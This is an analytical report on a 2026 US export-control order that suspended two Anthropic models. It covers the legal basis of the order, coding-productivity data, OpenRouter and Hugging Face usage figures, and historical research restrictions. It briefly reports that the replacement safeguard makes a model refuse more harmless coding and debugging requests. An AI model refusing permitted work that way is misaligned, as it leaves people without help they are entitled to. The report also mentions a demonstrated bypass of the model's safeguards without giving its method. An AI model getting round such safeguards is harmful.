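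Mythos 5 should have been easier to restrict by nationality, because Anthropic had chosen the organisations that used it. But Anthropic didn't know which of their employees were foreign, and a large American bank or software company is likely to have many. The 26 June exemption avoided this problem by listing the organisations and allowing their foreign staff to use the model. Officials were still restricting access by recipient, but no longer by nationality. A list was practical for about a hundred organisations but would not have worked for the public, and Fable 5 came back only when the controls ended.

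The shutdown is strong evidence that Anthropic could not separate permitted users from barred ones on a Friday evening, but much weaker evidence that it couldn't do so with six months' notice. Banks already check the identity of millions of customers, and a developer could ask business customers to certify that their staff are permitted users. These checks would be slow and intrusive, and many small customers might give up, but most large American companies could probably keep their access.

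Nationality was also a poor guide to the people who worried the government. Lutnick's letter described a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would get the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. An intelligence service can use an American front company or borrow an American's account, so even a perfect nationality check would have missed some of these users while excluding foreigners who posed no such risk, such as British nurses.

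### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal provisions, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. One lets BIS restrict exports that might serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that second power before. The essay describes it as odd that Lutnick relied on a rule about a few countries to restrict nationals of all countries, without explaining what military intelligence work the models would help with.

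The larger dispute is about whether Anthropic exported anything when a foreigner used its models, since the weights stayed on its servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the deemed-export rule covers releases of technology or source code, and that Anthropic's customers never received either. BIS said in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

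The government's best reply is probably that selling a foreign laboratory millions of Fable's answers may transfer much of the technology through distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into a release. The comparison is good, but distillation seems to be a more practical threat than reconstructing source code, and Anthropic has often complained of it. Even so, the risk comes from customers who send enormous numbers of questions, so it would justify limits on them more easily than a ban on a student who sends ten.

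Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the order's legal basis plausible but separates three things Commerce might have meant to control. The weights fit most easily into export law, but controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. A model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use something the regulations already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers would help anyone make. The government's case is weakest for the third possibility, access of any kind. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

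Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and they exist to govern civilian technology with military uses, such as advanced AI models. This is a good argument that the government may control a model's weights, but it doesn't establish that answering a question exports the model.

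Commerce had no obvious alternative. Its January 2025 classification for model weights was unenforced and did not cover API access. Sanctions law covers a wider range of dealings, and the Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The Next Web (2026) reports that an American customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under several statutes. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the company sued, which left little for an injunction to stop. Anthropic had obeyed within hours, so the order took full effect without any court deciding whether it was lawful. A government that wants only a few weeks' delay may therefore be able to get it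 without winning in court.

The theory that access is an export would probably not affect companies that host open-weight models. Under the published exclusion, a host running such a model for a foreign customer would have a strong argument that it is exporting nothing controlled. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might use the same exclusion, but that seems doubtful because Anthropic had not published either model's weights.

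### Measured effects on work and revenue

The best measurement of the order's effect comes from programmers' work. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment. Anthropic's coding tool can record which model helped write a change, so Hua could follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available and compare them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable. Hua counted how many of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, were accepted within seven days.

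After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, Hua estimated that access to Fable raised the acceptance rate by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The Fable users didn't slow down either, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it.

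The likely reason is that they had a substitute. During the suspension, about three-quarters of their pull requests that mentioned a Claude model mentioned Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable on a standard coding benchmark. Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tools work that the older model could already do. A government restriction on a model may therefore harm innovation much less than benchmark scores suggest, provided that the next best model stays available.

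But the measure could easily miss a real loss. Projects had accepted about 93% of these developers' pull requests before Fable existed, which left little room for improvement. In a sample Hua examined more closely, developers had approved 95% of the merged changes themselves, so acceptance mostly means that the author considered the work finished. Hua could not measure time saved or work that nobody attempted. The developers also had Fable for only three days, too short to build much around it. Losing a model after a year would probably be more disruptive.

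Many of them did not go back to Fable. Its share of their pull requests was 82% before the suspension, under 1% during it and 27% in the two weeks after its return. The drop looks like lost trust, but there are other possible explanations. Hua selected people who had used Fable in those first three days, which makes the starting share unusually high. Anthropic also began charging subscribers extra for Fable after 7 July, and its new safeguard blocked more harmless coding requests.

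The financial evidence is thinner. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's stock-market filing, notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Fable 5 returned on the first day of that quarter, so the order could have caused the slowdown only through a delayed effect, such as customers deciding not to renew. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) barely changed its central forecast after the order. Anthropic went public on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast, so any alarm the order caused among investors was short-lived.

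### Costs that people asserted

Security experts argued that the order hurt the people it was supposed to protect. More than 80 of them, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. A researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called it an "own goal" for national defence. Defenders certainly lost access. The American organisations on the list went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for other partners, including foreign ones. The claim that this caused harm is still an assertion, and measuring the harm would require counting the flaws these organisations repaired before, during and after the suspension.

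Critics also argued that the order did little to hinder attackers and that it hurt defenders, but the first argument weakens the second. Anthropic said that less capable models could find the same flaws Fable had found in the Amazon report. If so, both attackers and defenders could have used those models instead. The complaint about defenders is stronger for Mythos 5, which Anthropic said was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model at the time.

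Legion LegalTech said in its complaint that Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it became unavailable, so the company had probably lost a planned product more than an established one, though that could still be expensive for a small firm.

The order also cut off Anthropic's foreign employees until the exemption of 26 June. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and would, in the long run, make it harder for American developers to recruit abroad. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted many Chinese-born researchers would go home. Recruitment problems or departures would take years to appear in hiring figures, and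 an 18-day order may be too short to cause either.

Abroad, the main complaint was that American suppliers had become unreliable. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) writes that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026), a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem, whether or not it was proportionate, rather than an American "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The order's text supports this view of its intent because it treated British and Russian users alike, which is also why it alarmed allies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that controls this strict encourage buyers to look elsewhere and other countries to develop alternatives.

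There is little sign that the order made Anthropic hesitate to release new models. It released Sonnet 5 on the day Commerce lifted the controls and Opus 5 in late July. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but DW reports that the government had asked it to.

### The government's case and what it obtained

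Officials said they had acted as a last resort. According to David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, whose account Rozenshtein summarises, a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response for the order. Anthropic disputes how serious the problem was, saying in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that no safeguard in the industry is perfect.

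If officials were right about the danger, the order's main advantage was speed, since it took effect the same evening. The order also gave the government leverage. Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but it trained a new safeguard within three weeks of the order.

Anthropic says the new safeguard blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The safeguard also makes Fable refuse more harmless coding and debugging requests, which the company's systems pass to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass is.

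Some of this was already happening before the order. The company had given officials a preview of the model before release, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved Fable's launch. Anthropic describes its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The new safeguard was mostly a result of the order, and the promise of faster reporting was probably partly a result of it. Early access seems to have extended what the government already had.

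The danger the order removed is harder to estimate. Anthropic tested eight other models and found that all could reproduce the most worrying result in the Amazon report. They included its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Moonshot model that an American order to Anthropic could not affect. Anthropic also says that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If these accounts are accurate, the reported bypass added almost no risk. But Anthropic has an interest in saying so, and officials may have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a wider one.

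The government has given outsiders little information with which to judge the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, although CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July.

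### Haste and missing criteria

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick six days after the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked what evidence and criteria Commerce had used, whether other public models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process required by law before identifying an emerging technology. Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said an is-informed letter did not need one.

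BIS usually sends these letters about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that it has often used them to make chip companies seek licences for sales to specific Chinese buyers. The procedure suits that purpose because a company can stop one shipment without disturbing its other customers, and publicity might warn the buyer. Using it without public criteria is much harder to defend when the order covers every foreigner. Stefanie Kam, a China specialist quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), said that American firms could adapt to a narrow order but that a sweeping one risked pushing innovation offshore.

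Even if Commerce had published its criteria and given Anthropic a week's notice, the company would still have had to find out which of its users were foreign. But if Lutnick had named fifty organisations suspected of working for Chinese or Russian intelligence, even in a hasty order, Anthropic could have closed their accounts that evening and kept serving everyone else. Some of those organisations would have come back under other names, but they could also have evaded a nationality check.

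The missing criteria affect other developers too. The order came ten days after the White House chose voluntary pre-release reviews and disclaimed mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary route. Other developers therefore have good reason to treat the review as compulsory, but they still can't tell what result would get a model restricted.

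Customers face the same uncertainty, and it gives them a reason to prefer open weights, which nobody can withdraw. Even a US hospital that builds its security system on a hosted American model could lose access to the model without warning.

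## Usage data and the claim that restrictions slow or redirect innovation

Critics of restriction expect customers who fear losing a hosted American model to move to Chinese open-weight models and stay with them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, make one of the fullest versions of this case. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

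1. Many developers depend on open models.
2. Restrictions raise these developers' costs or make their plans less certain.
3. Good substitutes are close at hand.
4. Developers who switch to a substitute do not come back.
5. The country that restricts models therefore loses innovation and gains no security.

People use this argument against two policies. If the US government stops American companies from supplying models abroad, foreign developers have to find a replacement, which may well be Chinese. If it stops Americans from using Chinese models, American developers have to find a replacement. Critics often quote the same figures against both policies, but evidence that Chinese models are popular and good makes the first look less harmful to developers, who could switch to them, and the second more harmful.

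### Chinese models on OpenRouter

The most quoted usage figures come from OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to models from dozens of suppliers through one account. It measures usage in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of OpenRouter's token traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

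The first of those numbers is a share of all traffic, while the second is a share of traffic to the top few models only. The difference can be large. *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that six of the nine most used models in the week ending 22 November were Chinese. They handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, and the three American models in the top nine handled 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore had 85% of the top nine's traffic but perhaps only 53% of the total.

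The table below adds the 61% figure, which Dataconomy reported in February 2026, and earlier figures from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025). The earlier figures count only open-weight Chinese models.

| Period | Chinese share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest week, late 2024 | 1.2% | All tokens |
| Average, November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% | All tokens |
| Highest weeks of 2025 | Nearly 30% | All tokens |
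| February 2026 | 61% | Tokens of the top models |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | At least 53% | All tokens |
| Week to 22 November 2026 | 85% | Tokens of the top nine models |

The June 2026 order to Anthropic cannot explain the February figure, and American companies had also increased their use of Chinese models before the order. Chinese models' share of these companies' OpenRouter tokens averaged 4.5% in the first half of 2025 and has been above 30% every week since 8 February 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Human Progress. Fortune (2026) put the share at 58% by mid-July, a month after the order. The order may have contributed to that rise, but so may GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the order.

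Price is a more likely cause of most of the shift. OpenRouter's analysts say Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones, Fortune reports. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive says the switch saves millions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and use: a 10% lower price went with 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But they were comparing different models, and many of the cheap ones were not very good. Their result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a cheap model becomes nearly as good as an expensive one.

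OpenRouter's figures also cover only part of the market. They leave out the model developers' own APIs, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that people run on their own machines. People who use a routing service probably want to compare models and switch between them, so they may be more sensitive to price than most customers.

Token counts also weight automated work heavily, because an AI agent rereads its instructions and earlier results at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average agent request in October used 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person. By November, accounts that behaved like agents made 21% of requests and used 79% of tokens. A few companies running agents on a cheap model can therefore affect the totals more than thousands of people typing questions.

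Open-weight models handled 78% of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. If both figures describe the same week, a dollar bought about ten times as many tokens from open models as from closed ones. Open models' growth came mostly from new work. Closed models' share of tokens fell from 69% to 22% in a year, but total traffic grew so much that the number of tokens they handled rose about fifteenfold.

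Most of that new work went to Chinese developers. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), seven of the ten most used open-weight developers over the year were Chinese, and together they had 83% of open-weight tokens. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in these figures because it earns money when customers use many suppliers instead of buying directly from one. Some of the 2025 study's authors work at OpenRouter, and others work for Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenRouter investor.

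### Downloads, derivatives and national models

Hugging Face's download counts cover many developers whom OpenRouter misses. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream open language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads to the American models' 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also found that China passed the United States in 2025, but it put China's share of recent downloads at only 17.1%, so the estimated share depends heavily on which models researchers count.

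Download counts are weak evidence of how much people depend on a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including repeated requests from automated tests. A company that downloads a model once and then uses it to serve a million customers may add only one download to the count.

About three-quarters of the downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. A rule aimed at the most capable models would therefore affect few of these downloads, while a ban on all Chinese models would affect more than half.

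Total downloads understate the popularity of large American models. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 fell well short of theirs. American developers who lost access to large Chinese models would therefore have some widely used alternatives, though these might be less capable.

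Derivative models, which people make by training an existing model further, are better evidence of innovation because making them takes work. The share of new derivatives on Hugging Face that used a Chinese base model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026. However, many derivatives are minor adjustments that hardly anyone uses, and Lambert and Brand counted any with more than five downloads. Lambert also leads the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, and the figures support its case that the United States has fallen behind.

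Some governments have used Chinese weights too. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, all built on Qwen. They describe Rio's announcement, which came two days after the June order, as a response to it. The city may have timed the announcement to follow the order, but it could hardly have planned, adapted and tested a model in two days.

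These projects show that Qwen appeals to governments that want a model they control. But Graylin and Rosenwasser offer no evidence that Singapore or the Emirates would have chosen an American base model if US policy had been different. Qwen's quality and the freedom to modify it may have been reason enough.

### What developers would pay

If a Chinese model costs 60% to 90% less than a leading American one, a start-up that had to switch back would pay 2.5 to 10 times as much for the same number of tokens. This increase is probably an upper estimate of the harm, because the start-up could try an American open-weight model first. In July, *Kimi K3*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, said that a new open model from the American company Thinking Machines was strong but not in the same class as Kimi K3. That difference could matter a lot to a start-up that sells a programming agent,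 though it may hardly matter to one that sorts customer emails.

Hosted models can't replace open ones for every purpose. Brookings gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone, which needs a model on board because responses from a distant data centre would arrive too late.

A government can also discourage companies from using open models by creating uncertainty, without banning anything. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, predicted in a July 2026 post (republished by onusoz, 2026) that the administration would have agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models until banks and other regulated companies stopped using them. Officials had already considered such an advisory in 2025, according to an Axios report that Interconnects quotes. They had also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

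Patents may be a sign that companies are already cautious. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that US patents often mention models such as Llama and Claude but almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models commercially and avoid saying so in legal documents. Companies may instead be keeping the models out of products they want to patent. In that case uncertainty would be doing real harm, whereas leaving a model's name out of a patent application does very little.

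### Whether developers come back

If developers can easily adopt substitutes, they can easily switch back too. The claim that they won't return therefore needs another reason, such as lost trust or software that works well with only one model.

Aubakirova and colleagues followed groups of OpenRouter users who started using a model in the same month. Most users soon stopped using the model. The main exceptions were people who adopted a model when it first solved a problem that earlier models could not. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. Some DeepSeek users left and then returned, apparently after trying the alternatives.

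This is evidence against the idea that switching is usually permanent, but it also suggests that timing matters. If a government shuts out a supplier just as its model makes something new possible, the supplier might lose customers it would otherwise have kept for a long time. None of the users in the study had lost access to a model because of a government order. People who leave because they no longer trust a supplier may be slower to return than people who leave to save money.

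The lead among open models has also changed quickly. European models, mainly from the French company Mistral, were the basis for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% two years later. The share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These changes happened as better models appeared, without any restriction on models. China's lead could be just as brief if an American company published something better, although neither Europe nor the United States has yet regained its lead.

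### Did chip controls speed China up?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that US controls on advanced chips backfired by pushing Chinese companies to develop cheaper models and give them away, which may have helped those companies catch up. China's gap with the leading American developers narrowed while the controls were in force. But it might have narrowed faster without them, and the article includes no comparison that would rule this out.

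Jin and colleagues looked for a more direct link by counting how often people forked software projects on GitHub, which means copying a project into their own account to work on it. They compared the weeks around four US policy events between August 2022 and December 2024. Three were export-control rules, and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidises American chipmaking. For projects related to language models, forks associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

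This comparison is much weaker than it looks because Jin and colleagues inferred location from the time of day, counting forks up to hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If those hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records usually are, the Chinese count includes Europe's working day and New York's morning. It also covers 18 hours of the day and the American count only six, so a worldwide rise in interest would add more forks to the Chinese count. Other news could have caused such a rise, such as OpenAI's release of the full version of its o1 reasoning model three days after the December 2024 rule.

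The study also found that Chinese research on doing more with less computing power grew relative to American research after the October 2022 chip controls. But it compared the number of papers, not the share of each country's papers that were on this subject. Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly, which could produce the same pattern even if its emphasis hadn't changed. Jin and colleagues claim only to have found an association.

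The effect on openness is just as hard to establish. Ball calls China's openness partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls", because a company without enough chips to serve its customers can publish the weights and let others run the model. Moonshot's experience fits this explanation. Scientific American reports that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to release the weights. Interconnects gives a simpler explanation, that Chinese developers first published their models to get users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. The Chinese government had also endorsed open source in its 2021 five-year plan, before the main chip controls.

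Moonshot's shortage is also evidence that the controls hold Chinese companies back. Interconnects reports that all the Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than their American counterparts, and that researchers at Moonshot were shocked to hear how much a single OpenAI researcher might have. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did. If the controls had cut the company's chip purchases by four-fifths, it would still have had only half as much effective computing power after that gain. Moonshot might have made the same improvements with plenty of chips, since American developers want efficient models too.

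Some Chinese progress may have come from getting around the controls. Stout (2026) reports in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. If that is true, it shows that companies can evade the controls, but not that the controls make Chinese companies more inventive. Stout opposes the chip controls, but calls them "expensive speed bumps", which implies that they cause some delay.

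To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare companies that had different access to chips but were otherwise alike. Some Chinese developers probably stockpiled chips before October 2022 or could rent them abroad, while others could not. If the developers with the fewest chips later produced the best models, the controls probably helped China. If those developers became more efficient but still produced weaker models, the controls changed how they worked and slowed them down. Researchers could also compare Chinese developers with European ones of similar size that faced no such controls. They should measure the quality of each company's best model at a given date, because an efficient company can still be behind.

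### Open weights and investment in better models

People on both sides of this debate say they want faster innovation, but they don't always mean the same kind. In the July post, Ball wrote that "open-weight models are inherently decelerationist" because they discourage spending on the chips and data centres that better models need. According to cloudmagazin (2026), when pressed, Ball distinguished between adoption and development. On this view, open models spread existing AI about as quickly as closed ones but slow the development of better AI. A company has less reason to spend billions on a new model if a free one will soon match it.

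Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns its developer $1 billion a month until a free model catches up. The developer makes a $3 billion profit if its lead lasts eight months but loses $1 billion if it lasts four, so a developer that expects the shorter lead has no reason to start.

The same reasoning counts against restricting closed models. In June, Ball said that every week of delay cuts into the few months a laboratory has to earn back its costs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve "whatever 100 companies the US government will allow access".

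Stout replied to the July post for the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group. Stout argues that free substitutes are little threat to the most advanced models if customers keep paying for those models, and that if customers switch, the extra capability wasn't worth its price. By this reasoning, Ball can't claim both that the best models are far more valuable and that open ones will remove the reason to build them. Stout also points to Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows does and became the basis for profitable businesses in phones and cloud computing.

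The first part of this reply leaves out customers who value a better model but will wait for a free one. In the example above, users might get $20 billion of benefit from the new model, and its developer could still fail to recover the $5 billion it cost. Patents exist partly to deal with this problem, so Ball's two claims can both be true.

The comparison with Linux also has limits. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software depends mostly on donated labour, whereas training a model also takes a lot of expensive hardware and energy. If open developers rely on distillation, closed developers pay part of that cost. But Ball and Interconnects both doubt that distillation explains much of Kimi K3's performance.

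Stout's argument is better supported on what has happened so far. By late November 2026, spending on OpenRouter had grown to 8.4 times its early January level. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of that spending at the end of the period, so their revenue on the platform must have grown at least sixfold, even as open models came to account for most of the tokens. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at about $725 billion. Investment might have been higher without open competition, as Ball's argument implies, but there is no sign yet that it has collapsed.

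Interconnects accepts Ball's economic argument and welcomes the result. It argues that lower profits would slow the leading laboratories, but cheaper models would help ordinary businesses adopt AI, and everyone would have more time to deal with new capabilities. Whether open weights help innovation therefore depends partly on whether better models or wider use of existing ones matters more.

Even if Ball is right, stopping American companies from publishing weights would do little to protect investment, because Chinese open models would still compete with the closed ones. Stopping Americans from using Chinese models would protect investment better, but it would hurt the American start-ups that use them. Ball proposed neither ban, though his employer, OpenAI, would gain from weaker competition from open models. Microsoft (2026), which published an industry letter in favour of open weights,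 sells the cloud computing used to run open models.

### Less innovation, innovation abroad or a new supplier

Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek mainly shifted revenue between firms. Critics of restriction often treat American customers' adoption of Chinese models as lost American innovation, but Lindy went on developing its product, probably at lower cost, so American innovation may have gained from the switch. DeepSeek may not have received the money that Anthropic lost. Many American start-ups use Chinese models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, and a host often owes the developer nothing for using published weights.

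Innovation moves abroad when people in another country do work that Americans would otherwise have done. Singapore's national model is a doubtful example, because engineers in Singapore would presumably have adapted whichever base model their government chose. A start-up that left San Francisco because it could no longer use the models it needed would be a much clearer case. The published OpenRouter and Hugging Face figures don't track companies individually, so they can't be used to count such moves.

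A restriction reduces total innovation only if it prevents some work from happening anywhere. Much of the new work on OpenRouter probably exists because tokens became so cheap, and a ban on Chinese models would end some of it. The value of that work is hard to judge from token counts, because a token used for an adventure game counts the same as one used for a medical research tool. Aubakirova and colleagues found that more than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling, although automated programming has grown a great deal since. Researchers would learn more by comparing the products that similar companies, some affected by a restriction and some not, launched before and after it than by counting tokens.

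Market shares also can't support the claim that restricting models brings no security. OpenRouter's figures don't include an intelligence service that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own computers, or a criminal who gave up because they couldn't access the only good model.

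## What earlier restrictions on research tools, encryption and satellites did to innovation

Economists have studied restrictions involving laboratory mice, gene sequences and American exporters by comparing people affected with similar people who weren't, but few studies of AI models do this. Restricting a research tool seems to reduce later work by around a fifth or more, while a month without ChatGPT had a much smaller effect. The histories of encryption, communications satellites and satellite navigation lack such comparison groups, but they help explain why some controls held and others did not.

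### Engineered mice

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Oncomice are prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont demanded costly licences and yearly progress reports, and claimed rights over later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of these terms for academics. Academics then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). Access to a third kind, knock-out mice, did not change because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

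In a 2008 draft of *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues used this difference to measure the effect of openness. Scientists who work with an engineered mouse usually cite the article that introduced it, so citations are a reasonable record of use. The researchers tracked 2,223 such articles, about a tenth of them on DuPont's mice. After the agreements, yearly citations to the articles on DuPont's mice rose by 21% compared with the others. The gain was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006, so the full effect took years to appear.

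Most of the new citations came from researchers at institutions that had not used the mouse before, and many were on new subjects. The final article, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), confirms that openness brought in new researchers and more varied work, and finds that scientists did not create fewer new mice.

Some researchers may have switched from knock-out mice to DuPont's, but that probably explains little of the gain in citations. Switching would exaggerate the gain, because the comparison group would lose the citations that DuPont's mice gained. But citations to the unaffected mice kept rising slowly.

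The finding about newcomers is the most useful one for AI models. A laboratory with an established line of research will pay for a licence, but one with an unusual idea may not. A restriction on open weights could discourage the same kind of experiment, and nobody would notice the experiments that were never run. The finding about new mice applies less well to AI, because academics who create mice don't depend on selling them, whereas a company that spends billions of dollars on a model needs to earn the money back.

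### Gene sequences

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a restriction that everyone knew would be temporary. The company Celera raced a public project to sequence the human genome and released a draft in 2001. Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. These terms stopped mattering for each gene once the public project had sequenced it too, and the project had sequenced every gene by 2003.

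By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each gene that Celera sequenced first, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used 3% of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests and 5.4% of the others. This comparison overstates the harm, because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average.

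Williams therefore also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it was released. Researchers soon published on both groups at similar rates, but knowledge of how the later genes affect health stayed about a year behind for as long as Williams followed them. Across all methods, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

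This suggests that a temporary restriction can do lasting harm. If defenders got a model a year before everyone else, other researchers might end up a year behind in learning what it can do. The loss would probably matter less than it did with gene sequences, though, because a programmer who can't get one model can often use the next best, while someone studying Huntington's disease needs that particular gene. Models also go out of date within months, unlike gene sequences.

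Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. If the hope of charging for data made sequencing faster, the gain could outweigh the research that the charges discouraged. The argument that open weights discourage investment in better models involves the same trade-off.

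### Bans on ChatGPT

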